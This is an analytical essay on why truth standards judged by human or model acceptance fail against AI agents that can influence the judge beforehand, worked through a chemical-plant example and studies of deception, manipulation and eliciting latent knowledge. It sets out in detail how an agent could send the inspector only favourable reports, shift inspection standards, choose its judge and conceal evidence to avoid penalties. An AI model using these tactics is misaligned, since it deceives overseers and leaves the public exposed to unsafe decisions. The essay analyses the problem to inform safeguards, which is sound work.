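# Why judging truth by human acceptance fails to constrain an AI that can influence its judge beforehand

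## What does it mean to count a statement as true because people judge it true?

Researchers have proposed that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should say only what is true, and some developers now write rules requiring this. These systems are mostly language models, programs that produce text and, increasingly, carry out tasks by themselves. Applying such a rule requires a judge to decide which statements are true. In practice, the judge is a person, a panel, or a second model that has learned to predict what people would decide. A judgement-based standard counts a statement as true if the judge accepts it.

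A judgement-based standard works as long as the judge's verdict follows the facts. An AI that can act before the verdict may be able to prevent this by changing what the judge believes, sees or counts as evidence. Such action, called prior influence, can make a false statement pass. The argument that judgement-based standards fail for this reason grew out of research on truthfulness standards, on teaching AI systems what people want, and on finding out what a model knows.

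### Four properties of one sentence

Suppose an AI manages a chemical plant. Before each restart it reports to a safety inspector: "This plant is safe to run."

The report is true if the plant is safe, whatever anyone thinks. The AI believes the report if its internal picture of the plant matches what the report says. An AI is truthful if it says what is true, and honest if it says what it believes. The inspector, who is the judge, accepts the report if she signs the form. She would accept it under better conditions if she would still sign after a month with the full maintenance records, a second set of instruments and nobody rushing her.

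A report can easily have some of these properties without the others. If a pipe that no sensor covers has a hairline crack, the AI may report that the plant is safe and believe it, and the inspector may sign, even though the report is false. A month of study might or might not reveal the crack, so even the improved verdict could be wrong. If the AI has detected the crack and reports safety anyway, it is dishonest, but the signature on the form looks the same. A nervous inspector may also refuse to sign for a plant that is safe.

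Only the inspector's acceptance leaves a record that a regulator can file or a developer can use.

### Why rules and training fall back on the verdict

A regulator can write a procedure for finding out the truth about the plant into a regulation, but not the truth itself, because it isn't a quantity anyone can look up. The procedure ends with someone judging what is true.

The same holds for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of shaping language models, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Then they adjust the first model so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. The adjustment therefore depends on the raters' opinions, and when raters mistake a false answer for a correct one, the training rewards the false answer. For some claims, developers can replace opinion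 with a mechanical check, such as running code or passing a proof through a proof checker. Developers have no such check for "This plant is safe to run," because its truth depends on how much risk counts as safe and on parts of the plant that nobody has looked at.

Human verdicts are still useful to train on. Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, expected that optimising human judgements would do much to make language models more truthful in the short term. Hilton, then working at OpenAI, also reported signs that the method was breaking down with WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that looked up sources and cited them. Hilton proposed a target for truthful models. In ordinary use, 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims should contain no negligent falsehoods, and 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should fail to elicit one in ten exchanges. Someone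 has to count the falsehoods to check whether a model meets this target.

### The 2021 proposal

Hilton took the term "negligent falsehood" from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which had worked out in some detail what a truthfulness standard would look like. Evans and colleagues wrote in the period of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that made many false statements, but mostly to no purpose. They worried that later systems might say whatever would close a sale or serve some other end, and might do so in personal conversations with millions of people.

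A ban on all falsehoods would be unworkable because neither the people who check compliance nor the AI can always know what is false. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed banning negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

Evaluators would first use everything known about the case, including facts that came to light later, to decide whether the statement was unacceptably likely to be false. The paper calls this the ground truth process. They would then ask whether the AI was negligent. One method is to compare its statement with what other systems built for similar purposes would say in the same position. Another is to have both the evaluators and a benchmark group of AI systems score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and to count it as a violation if both scores fall below a set threshold.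 In the plant, the report that missed an undetectable crack would be false but not negligent, while a report that ignored a pressure reading any comparable system would have noticed would be negligent.

A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still break the rule if the AI makes it with far more certainty than the evidence supports. An AI in doubt can say so or stay silent. An AI that never says anything fully satisfies the rule, which is why the paper recommends that developers also aim for usefulness.

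Certification bodies would test systems against the standard before release, and adjudication bodies would use it to rule on complaints about what released systems had said. The evaluators might be a small group of experts, a decentralised crowd like Wikipedia's editors, or people working closely with other AI systems.

Evans and colleagues argue against banning only harmful falsehoods, because an adjudicator would then have to trace a statement's consequences through events far beyond it, which is difficult and expensive. Such a rule would also miss people who suffered indirectly or never realised that they had been deceived. They preferred truthfulness to honesty partly for convenience too, since evaluators can then check a statement against the world without first establishing what a model believes. These are good reasons, but under the narrow rule evaluators disregard both why the AI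 made a statement and how any particular listener reacts to it. They therefore don't assess what the AI did to the listener beforehand, unless it did it by stating falsehoods.

The 2021 paper itself acknowledges that evaluators should understand a topic at least as well as the system they evaluate. If they understand less and cannot verify a claim, they can penalise it, which denies users the benefit of the system's superior knowledge, or assume it is correct, which lets the system lie freely. The paper could set this problem aside because a group of human experts still outperformed AI on almost every question. It predicted that this would change, and in some fields it has. In the extreme case, the paper suggests, people judging an advanced AI might resemble a hunter-gatherer trying to assess the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

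They also feared that political interests might take over the bodies that decide what is true and use them for propaganda or censorship, or that a mistaken consensus might harden. Their suggested protections include letting AI systems put forward unorthodox views with suitable caveats, treating many rulings as provisional, and publishing as much of the reasoning as possible. These protections address pressure from people and honest error. But if a political party can influence an evaluator, a capable AI probably can too, and the AI has a stake in the ruling.

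### What developers require in 2026

The proposal is now five years old, and the two leading developers that publish rules on honesty have taken a somewhat different course. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks that Claude sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which this report calls a requirement of honesty. The rule excludes even white lies. Claude should also never try to create a false impression through actions, selective emphasis or technically true remarks, or influence people by means that bypass their rational agency. Honesty is not one of the document's absolute rules, but Anthropic wants it to work as something close to one.

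OpenAI sets out its rules in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. The assistant should be polite but not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of the user's interests. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* followed on October 29 and reorganised the rules around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy. Users can still explicitly override principles at the level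 where OpenAI placed truthfulness in March.

In their written guidelines, both companies ask for more than acceptance by a judge, but that doesn't ensure their models will behave accordingly. OpenAI describes "Be honest" as a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". It trains models towards the Spec and evaluates them against it, and both activities require a verdict on what the model did. OpenAI also concedes that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

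### Truthfulness and credibility

Evans and colleagues call an AI truthful if it mostly avoids falsehoods, especially negligent ones. Critics have objected that this definition confuses the goal with what can be measured. They would keep "truthful" for an AI that makes only true statements, and use "credible" for one that rarely states egregious untruths. Since the judge decides what counts as egregious, being credible amounts to rarely being caught in a clear falsehood. People who write a standard aim at truthfulness but enforce credibility, as their own certification and adjudication process defines it.

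For many statements, the difference between being true and being judged true is negligible. If the AI gives the date of the plant's last inspection, anyone can look it up, so the easiest way to avoid being caught is to give the right date. The difference grows where checking is hard or patchy. The most efficient way for a developer to meet the standard is to optimise for credibility, which may not mean optimising for truth. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Evans and colleagues give a small example: if evaluators divide the number of falsehoods by the number of claims, a system can improve its score by adding many obviously true claims.

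They give a more worrying example when they discuss personalised conversation. An AI could tell the truth to people who know a subject and lie to those who know least about it, so that nobody who could expose the lies would hear them. Such a system would be highly credible. It might also mislead people without saying anything false, which a ban on falsehoods would not prevent.

### Truth as a goal and truth as a constraint

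An AI's instructions can include truth in two different ways. The AI can have truth as its goal, so that it does better the more true and informative things it says. Or it can have another goal, such as output, profit or a cure for a disease, and a rule that it may pursue that goal only through plans in which it says nothing false.

The second arrangement makes truth a constraint. If *U*(*p*) stands for how well a plan *p* serves the AI's goal, the AI's problem is:

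choose *p* to maximise *U*(*p*), subject to: every statement *s* in *p* is true.

The constraint removes some plans from consideration, and the AI chooses the best of those that remain. Anthropic describes its absolute prohibitions this way, as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions" that the model does not weigh against other considerations. A penalty for each falsehood would work differently, because an AI that stood to gain enough could accept the penalty and state the falsehood anyway.

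An AI whose goal is truth achieves nothing by staying silent, whereas an AI for which truth is a constraint may always stay silent and will speak when that helps with something else. If the plant manager's goal is truth, it has a reason to look for the crack. If its goal is output, it has a reason to get the plant running, and it cares about the sentence "this plant is safe to run" because the inspector will not allow a restart without it.

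The argument about prior influence concerns the constraint, which is also the form that a ban on negligent falsehoods takes: the AI sells hats or runs plants, and the ban limits what it may say along the way. But since nobody can supply the truth of *s* directly, the people who enforce the rule have to substitute a test they can carry out. The problem the AI actually faces becomes:

choose *p* to maximise *U*(*p*), subject to: the judge accepts every statement *s* in *p*.

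Whether the judge accepts a statement depends both on the plant, which determines whether the statement is true, and on what the judge is like on the day she decides. A plan that begins weeks earlier can include steps that change her.

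## How can an earlier action make a later statement pass as true?

The shortest such plan has two steps. The AI first does something that affects the judge, then makes the statement it needs her to accept. The rule applies only to the second step.

### The two-step model

The AI is an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Let *h*₀ be the judge's initial state, including her beliefs, the documents she has read, how much she trusts the agent and how she interprets the words of the rule. The agent takes an action *a*, which moves her to a new state *h*₁(*a*). It then makes a statement *s*, and the rule requires that the judge in state *h*₁(*a*) accept *s*.

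If *A*(*h*) is the set of statements that a judge in state *h* would accept, the agent's problem is:

choose *a* and *s* to maximise *U*(*a*, *s*), subject to: *s* is in *A*(*h*₁(*a*)).

Here *U* includes all the plan's gains and losses, including any loss from taking the first step. In an ordinary constraint, the set in that last position is fixed. A speed limit, for example, stays the same however a driver prepares for the journey. In this problem, the set of permitted statements depends on *a*, so the agent partly chooses its own constraint. The judge may reject a statement today, but the agent can still use it if some available action leads to a state in which she accepts it.

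The agent can always do nothing, so it can still make any statement the judge would have accepted without its influence. Each new way of influencing her can therefore only add to the statements she will accept. As an agent becomes more capable, the same rule excludes fewer statements.

The rule often does not apply to the first step, *a*, because many useful actions are not statements, such as deciding which documents to send, when to send them and whom to ask. If *a* is a statement, it has to pass, but only with the judge as she is when she hears it.

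A system that compares plans by their value of *U* will pick one that influences the judge whenever that plan scores highest, whether or not the system intends to deceive anyone. Influence can also be good. An agent that teaches the inspector to read ultrasound scans of pipework changes her state too, but makes her a better judge. The rule doesn't distinguish the lesson from the trick, because it depends only on whether she accepts the statement at the end.

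### Four true reports

Suppose the inspector gives "this plant is safe to run" a probability of 0.30, and will sign the form if that probability reaches 0.80. The plant's records contain four reports, all accurate. Two favour safety, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.2, meaning such a report is 3.2 times as likely to turn up at a safe plant as at an unsafe one. The other two count equally strongly against safety, each with a ratio of 1/3.2.

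Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, says to turn the starting probability into odds and multiply by the ratio for each report. (This assumes that the reports are independent of one another once the condition of the plant is given.) A probability of 0.30 means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The results depend on what the agent sends:

| Reports the inspector sees | Odds of safety | Probability |
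|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| One favourable | 1.37 | 0.58 |
| Both favourable | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Both unfavourable | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.43 | 0.30 |

With the full file, the ratios cancel and her probability that the plant is safe stays at 0.30. With only the two favourable reports, it rises to 0.81 and she signs. The documents she read are true and her arithmetic is correct, but she treats the two reports as if they had reached her by chance, when the agent picked them. If her original 0.30 was well judged, about 70 of every 100 plants with a file like this one are unsafe, and she would sign for every one of them.

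The margin in this example is thin. To move from a probability of 0.30 to 0.80, the inspector needs a combined ratio of 9.33, and the two reports give 10.24. If she suspected that the missing paperwork was even slightly unfavourable and cut the ratio by a tenth, she would refuse. A larger file gives the agent more margin. With ten reports, split evenly, the five favourable ones would raise her probability to 0.993, and she would have to cut the ratio by a factor of about 36 before she refused.

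A fully rational judge who knew how the agent chose the reports would allow for the missing ones, but people often fail to. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a game where lying was impossible. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers when it was accurate. In theory, staying silent should not help the sender. Senders with a 5 will reveal it, so receivers should take silence to mean 4 or less. That gives senders with a 4 a reason to reveal theirs, and so on until silence can only mean 1.

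In the main sessions, which had 324 participants, about 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most senders with a 2 did not. Withholding a 2 maximised a sender's expected earnings, because receivers guessed too high when the sender revealed nothing. Receivers knew that senders hid 1s, but they underestimated how often senders revealed 2s and 3s, so they expected too many of the hidden numbers to be 2s and 3s.

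When Jin and colleagues told players the true number after every round, their play eventually matched the theory's prediction over 45 rounds. Without that feedback it did not, even when players saw overall statistics late in the session on how often senders revealed each number. A safety inspector is more like the players without feedback, because she may approve an unsafe plant and hear nothing about it for years.

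The receivers may not have worked out what the senders were doing. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) ruled out that explanation by telling participants exactly how a computer would select their evidence, and letting them start only after they had answered questions about the procedure correctly. The task was to estimate the average of six numbers drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average lay above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, topping these up to three if there were fewer, and left out the rest.

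Suppose a participant guesses "above" and sees four numbers that average 130. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. Many participants answered as if the hidden numbers did not exist, which here would mean answering 130. Among those whose answers followed a stable rule, 87% corrected for the hidden numbers either fully or not at all.

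Enke also found that an on-screen reminder of the numbers people could not see cut the neglect roughly in half, which suggests that they had not thought of the missing evidence. Making the calculation more complicated increased the neglect, even when the hidden number was no harder to work out. The effect of the reminder is encouraging for anyone designing an inspection form, but the effect of complexity is less so, because an agent that compiles the file also decides how complicated it is. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people learned from the results of others.

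These participants were judging numbers in a laboratory. A professional inspector with a checklist of required documents would probably do better, but the checklist would protect her only against omissions that its writer foresaw.

### Trust, standards and the choice of judge

An agent's earlier action *a* can change the verdict by selecting evidence, but it can also change how much the judge relies on what the agent tells her. Suppose the agent sends the inspector no reports and only states that the plant is safe. Starting from a 0.30 probability that the plant is safe, she will sign on the agent's word alone if she thinks it always recognises a safe plant and calls an unsafe one safe less than about 11% of the time. The agent can earn that reputation by making accurate claims about things it gains nothing by lying about, such as tank levels and the dates of past inspections. It can then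 rely on that reputation when it states that the plant is safe.

A single sentence may be enough to sway an AI judge. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that decide whether another AI has completed a task. The judges could check the result themselves by running code, querying databases and opening files. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it.

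In one case the task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but marked the work as failed in deference to the supposed expert. In between two-thirds and three-quarters of the harmful reversals by the two judges built on Anthropic's Claude models, the judge likewise investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then overrode it. In runs with longer investigations, these two judges reversed themselves more often, while the two open-weight judges did so less often. A judge can therefore have access to the evidence and still rule against it.

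The note swayed the judge far more when it was worded as a flat assertion than as a request to check, and more when it credited the claim to a domain expert than to another AI judge. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues wrote the notes themselves to measure bias, so the experiment doesn't show an agent influencing its own judge. Two of their findings also suggest that an agent would find this harder. The note worked best in the judge's instructions or in a closing message, neither of which the agent being evaluated usually writes. It had roughly half the effect among the agent's recorded steps, which the agent does write. And on four of the five sets of tasks, judges were easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work, but an agent seeking approval needs them to pass bad work.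 The notes still had some effect in both cases.

The agent can also change the standard that the judge applies. Suppose it helps draft the inspection guidelines, and the threshold for signing falls from 0.80 to 0.50. One favourable report is then enough, because it raises the inspector's confidence to 0.58. The guidelines might also redefine "safe to run" as "no alarm in the past thirty days". The inspector could then accept the statement with complete confidence, and it may even be true under the new definition, but the people who live near the plant will still read her signature in the old sense. Such changes can happen gradually, over many revisions, without any signature looking wrong under the guidelines in force at the time.

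Finally, the agent may be able to choose among judges without changing any of them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Banking brings the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, so a child who knows all this asks the mother. Both parents would answer sincerely and neither has changed their mind, but the child determines the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable because the learner's actions can shift its expected outcome. They discuss an AI that learns its goals from people, but choosing who judges a factual statement works the same way.

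At the plant, the agent might schedule the restart for a week when a different inspector is on duty. If that inspector starts from a probability of 0.60, a single favourable report raises it to 0.83, and he signs. In the model, *h*₁(*a*) then describes a different person.

An agent can combine these routes, and a measure that blocks one may leave the others open. A rule that every report must reach the inspector would stop the agent from selecting the evidence, but it would not stop the agent from changing the definition of "safe" or the duty roster.

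### Making the statement true

The agent can also get the signature by repairing the plant. This too is an earlier action that leads the inspector to accept a statement she would have rejected, but it works by changing the facts. We can distinguish such an action from one that only influences the inspector by asking whether it would still change the verdict if the plant's condition stayed the same. Withholding the report on a cracked pipe would, whereas replacing the pipe changes the verdict by making the plant safer.

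The test fails for statements about the judge herself. If the agent says "you will be happy with this plant", it can make the statement true by persuading her. The same is often true of claims about what people think, want or will choose, where influencing the world and influencing the verdict can be the same thing.

Whether the plant is safe to restart is separate from whether the inspector accepts that it is. A rule that tested truth would allow the restart only after a repair, but a rule that tests acceptance also allows it if the agent influences the inspector instead, so the agent will choose the method that leaves it with the larger net gain. Suppose the restart is worth 10 to the agent's goal, the repair subtracts 6 and influencing the inspector subtracts 1. Repairing leaves a net gain of 4 and influence leaves 9. If the plant needed no repair and an honest file would convince the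 inspector, the agent would have no reason to use influence. The argument therefore applies to cases where the truth is unfavourable or hard to demonstrate.

### Penalties for later exposure

One response is to punish the agent if someone discovers the deception. The ban on negligent falsehoods already lets evaluators use facts that emerge after a statement, so they could re-evaluate the statement if someone later finds all four reports.

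Keep the gain of 10 and the influence cost of 1, and suppose there is a 5% chance that someone later exposes the plan. The agent then loses the gain and pays a penalty. Writing *q* for the chance of exposure and *P* for the penalty, the plan's expected value is:

(1 − *q*) × 10 − 1 − *q* × *P*

With a penalty of 100, this comes to 9.5 − 1 − 5 = 3.5, so the plan is still better than doing nothing. With a penalty of 1,000, it comes to 9.5 − 1 − 50 = −41.5, so the plan is much worse than doing nothing. The plan breaks even at a penalty of 170.

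Penalties below that point can still work if the agent has a good enough honest alternative. In the example, repairing the plant is worth 4, and a penalty of 100 lowers the value of influencing the judge to 3.5, so the agent is better off repairing. If the repair cost 7 instead of 6, it would be worth only 3, and the same penalty would fail.

All these figures assume a fixed 5% chance of exposure, but the agent may be able to lower it. Exposure is a later verdict by an auditor, a court or a journalist, and the agent may be able to influence it by the same routes as the first verdict. It might file the unfavourable reports where nobody will look, or suggest an innocent explanation for an early leak. Even with a penalty of 1,000, the plan has a positive expected value whenever the chance of exposure is below about 0.9%. If the agent can bring that chance down to 0.5%, the plan is worth 9.95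 − 1 − 5 = 3.95, and the agent could spend almost that much on concealment and still gain.

Raising the penalty also makes concealment more valuable. Reducing the risk of exposure by one percentage point is worth 1.1 to the agent when the penalty is 100, and 10.1 when it is 1,000. If people respond to a more capable agent only by raising the penalty, they give it more reason to reduce the risk of exposure, and reducing that risk far enough could make the penalty harmless.

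A penalty deters an agent only if the agent can't reduce the chance of exposure below some minimum. Physical consequences sometimes set that minimum. If an unsafe plant has a 2% chance of an explosion that investigators would certainly trace to the missing reports, a penalty of 1,000 gives the plan an expected loss of 11.2, however well the agent manages its paperwork. Harm that spreads thinly, appears decades later or has many possible causes sets no such minimum.

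Very large penalties can also silence honest agents, because they fall on honest mistakes too. Suppose a careful agent never influences anyone but has a 1% chance of an adverse ruling whenever it reports on a plant. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected value of speaking is 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so the agent does better to stay silent, which a truthfulness rule always permits. The plant's owners then lose a useful report.

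### What the argument needs

The argument depends on four conditions:

1. The agent acts before the verdict.
2. It can predict, at least roughly, how its action will affect the judge.
3. It plans across steps, accepting a cost now for a gain later.
4. The judge who rules on the statement is the one the agent has influenced.

A system that answers only one question from a stranger has little opportunity to influence its judge beforehand, although the opening paragraphs of a long answer can still prepare the reader for its last sentence. An agent that runs a plant for months has much more opportunity, because it sends reports, schedules inspections and may supply most of what the inspector knows.

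The AI's prediction of the judge needn't be accurate. Without a penalty, a plan that gives up 1 point of reward for a chance at 10 is worth trying if it works more than one time in ten. Training may also teach the AI to predict the judge without anyone asking for it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can reward answers about it based only on things they observe, not directly on whether the sun shone.

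Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead be an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would mark correct rather than the one it believes. Their theorem concerns how an agent answers, and doesn't show that it will try to change its evaluator. But an agent that can work out what its evaluator would accept has much of what it needs to compare how different actions would affect her.

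Planning across steps matters because influencing the inspector means giving up some reward now to make a later statement acceptable. An agent that chose each action only for its immediate reward would never do this, and some proposed training methods aim to produce such agents. But the agent doesn't have to do the planning itself. If developers reward whole sequences of actions according to whether the final statement passed, training can reinforce the early steps that helped it pass, even in a model that never represents the inspector's state of mind.

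The fourth condition is that the agent can influence the person who signs the form. Ordinarily it can, because that person has been reading its reports for months. If the form went instead to an inspector whom the agent had never dealt with and could not choose, and who received all four reports from someone else, the agent would gain nothing by sending the first inspector a favourable selection. Proposals to refer the question to a judge the agent cannot influence try to remove this condition.

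## Would requiring real truth, or honesty, stop the manipulation?

Suppose the people who enforce the rule had a perfect detector of false statements, and the agent could not affect it. Whether the agent met the constraint would then depend on the facts again. If the plant were unsafe, the agent could not get "this plant is safe to run" past the detector by influencing the inspector first.

Requiring truth or honesty would be an improvement. Where the law requires the agent itself to state that the plant is safe before a restart, an unsafe plant would stay shut. But the agent wanted to make that statement only to get a signature, and people sign because of what they believe, however they came to believe it. An inspector who has read the two favourable reports and neither of the unfavourable ones may sign without any assurance from the agent.

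### Misleading people without saying anything false

Critics of the 2021 truthfulness proposal have described several cases that a perfect detector would miss. In one, a listener expects a warning system to output "everything is fine" on normal days and "kittens are cute" after a nuclear launch. On a normal day the system outputs "kittens are cute". The detector doesn't flag the statement because it is true, but the listener believes there has been a launch and runs for shelter.

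The detector could check what the signal means under the arrangement instead of what the words mean. That works here because there are only two signals and everyone knows the code, but ordinary remarks have no such code. If the agent mentions that the plant's maintenance chief irons his overalls, the inspector may revise her opinion of his diligence, his temper and the condition of the plant's pipes. Some of these revisions will make her beliefs more accurate and others will make them less so. A rule against every misleading revision would forbid almost any description of anyone. If the rule instead required only that her beliefs improve on balance, the agent could offset one important false belief with a dozen trivial true ones.

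A true statement can also lead to a false conclusion because the listener reasons badly. "No alarm has sounded for thirty days" may be true at a plant where the cracked pipe has no alarm. The inspector understands the sentence correctly but wrongly infers from it that the pipes are sound. An agent that can predict her mistake can lead her to that conclusion without stating it.

Several agents can do this together. Suppose the inspector already believes, wrongly, that every pipe has a sensor. One agent tells her that the sensors are in good order, and another that none of them shows a fault. Both statements are true, and the only false part is what she already believed. If the detector is perfect, the false part has to come from her, because true statements cannot together imply a false one. A rule that bans only negligent falsehoods allows more manipulation. If evaluators accept any claim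 that is at least 80% likely to be true, four independent claims at 85% each will pass, though the chance that all four are true is 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

Silence can mislead for a similar reason. If the inspector expects the agent to mention any crack it knows about, she will take a report that leaves out the pipes to mean that they are sound. Listeners also draw conclusions from a lack of confidence, although Evans and colleagues held that a less confident statement is always less likely to break their rule. When a system with a reputation for expertise says only that a question is difficult, people infer that the experts are divided. And if an agent is right 80% of the time when it claims "very low confidence", its regular users will learn to read those words as 80%. An agent can avoid misleading people by its silence only if it is silent in all similar cases, whether the news is good or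 bad.

Fiction makes no claims about the real world. The agent could send the inspector a novel in which a nervous official closes a safe factory and ruins a town. She knows the story is invented, but it may still make that kind of mistake come to mind more easily at the next inspection, and people tend to overestimate the probability of things that come to mind easily.

How much manipulation a perfect detector would prevent depends on how well these methods replace lying. The critics compare a manipulative AI to a chess program that may not give checkmate with its queen but would still beat nearly everyone in other ways. They also worry that people who know an agent never states a falsehood will become less careful about everything else it does, whereas an agent that lies clumsily at least teaches them to distrust it.

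Nobody has measured either effect, but there is reason to expect the ban to help, since misleading someone with true statements takes longer than lying and requires suitable facts. In the earlier example, where repair cost 6 and influence only 1, the agent would do better to repair the plant if the ban raised the cost of influence above 6. The ban might raise that cost much less for a highly persuasive agent.

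### Asking the agent whether it has misled someone

Evans and colleagues answered cases like these with what they called truthfulness amplification. People can question a mostly truthful AI about its earlier statements, for instance by asking whether a trusted third party would consider one of them misleading. This would be powerful if a perfect detector checked the answers. When the inspector asks "Did you leave out any report that counts against a restart?", the agent cannot answer no if it did.

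The AI can decline to answer, because a rule about statements always permits silence. The inspector would therefore have to treat a refusal as a yes. Jin and colleagues found that people often fail to draw that kind of conclusion on their own, so it would be better to write this step into the procedure.

A more serious objection is that the listener has to know what to ask. According to the critics, an agent that knows little about her cannot reliably avoid misleading her, because it can't tell what she will infer. But if it knows her well enough to avoid misleading her, it can also predict when she will be too busy or too trusting to ask a follow-up question, and mislead her then.

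Software could solve the timing problem by asking the agent the same questions after every report. The critics themselves think this method is promising for specialists who test a system before release. But a fixed list of questions covers only the tricks its writer foresaw. Also, when several agents have each contributed a harmless fact, each may be able to truthfully deny that its own statement was misleading.

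A catch-all question such as "Have you misled me in any way that I would object to?" has no such gaps, but the true answer depends on what the inspector would object to, and the agent may have spent months influencing that. If she has come to regard missing reports as a formality, the agent can truthfully say no. The detector does not protect her in this case, because the agent has made its answer true by changing what she objects to.

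### Teaching and manipulation

A rule that instead forbade the agent to change the judge at all would stop the agent from telling the inspector about the crack, because anything informative changes the person who hears it. The rule would also forbid the lesson in reading ultrasound scans.

A strict rule of truth also works badly for teaching. A chemistry teacher who draws electrons circling the nucleus like planets tells the class something false, yet the pupils know more afterwards. Whether a simplification is good depends on what the learner needs it for. A diagram of the plant that omits the drains will serve someone worried about explosions, but it will mislead someone who wants to know whether the plant could pollute the river.

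The rule therefore has to separate acceptable influence from manipulation. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, tried to define the difference for AI systems that act only by producing text. Working at DeepMind, they began with deception and adapted a definition from research on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if:

1. the receiver registers something, *Y*, from the sender, which may include the withholding of a signal;
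2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if *Y* meant that *X* was the case; and
3. *X* is not the case.

This definition covers much of what the perfect detector misses. The inspector sees a file of favourable reports and signs. Signing would be appropriate if the complete records were favourable, but they are not. The definition doesn't require proof that the agent intended to deceive her. It does require that the agent benefit from her response, either because the response increases its reward in training or because it serves another goal that the agent's behaviour suggests. Kenton and colleagues included this condition to distinguish deception from error. They count white lies as deception because they want people to know whether an AI's statements are true, even when a falsehood would benefit the listener.

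Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about it. On one account, it is influence that bypasses a person's rational deliberation, which is close to the wording of Anthropic's rule for Claude. But it isn't clear what counts as bypassing. Graphic pictures of the harm smoking does may bypass deliberation, yet many people would hesitate to call them manipulative. The account also doesn't seem to cover the case of the favourable file, since the inspector deliberated carefully about everything in front of her.

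A rival account treats manipulation as trickery that gives someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This covers the file, but leaves out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which can work on a person who has made no mistake. Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that gives the person something to lose by refusing. That description fits an agent that threatens to stop sending sensor data, but not one that secretly selects the data.

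Kenton and colleagues combined the three, calling an AI's communication manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the AI because of bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. They admit that this definition is very broad, since it includes the smoking pictures and possibly a sad story or a joke that depends on a moment's misunderstanding. They accept the breadth for safety, because they would rather know about all such influence and decide afterwards which of it is harmful.

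By this definition, an accurate ultrasound lesson is not manipulation, even if the agent gains from it. But suppose the agent teaches the inspector only the one kind of scan on which this plant looks good. Everything she learns is correct, but she now relies on that scan too heavily. Someone has to decide how heavily a good inspector would rely on it before we can call her state of mind faulty, so the definition settles only the easy cases without a judge. Accounts that compare a person's conclusion with the one she would have reached under good conditions also need someone to describe those conditions.

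Enforcing the definition brings back the original problem. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could use human feedback to penalise manipulative language, but note that this works only if the raters have not been manipulated themselves. They suggest that someone other than the person who talked to the AI might do the rating.

### Eliciting what the agent believes

An honesty requirement asks the agent to report what it believes. An honest agent that has detected the crack will say so when the inspector asks, and one that has chosen which reports she sees will admit it. No one would then need a separate way to detect falsehoods. But developers would have to train the agent to report its beliefs without being able to observe them directly.

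*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI looks for actions whose predicted results they would rate highly. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that the footage looks the same as if the diamond were still there.

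The predictor can only predict the footage from a tampered camera if it has, in some form, worked out that the tampering will happen. Christiano and colleagues want to elicit this latent knowledge. The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough that people are sure of the right answers, and hope that it answers just as honestly when the scenes become too complicated for people to judge.

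The training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator looks up the predictor's information and puts it into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. In the simple scenes, the person is always right, so the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same scores. If the people labeling the training scenes make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

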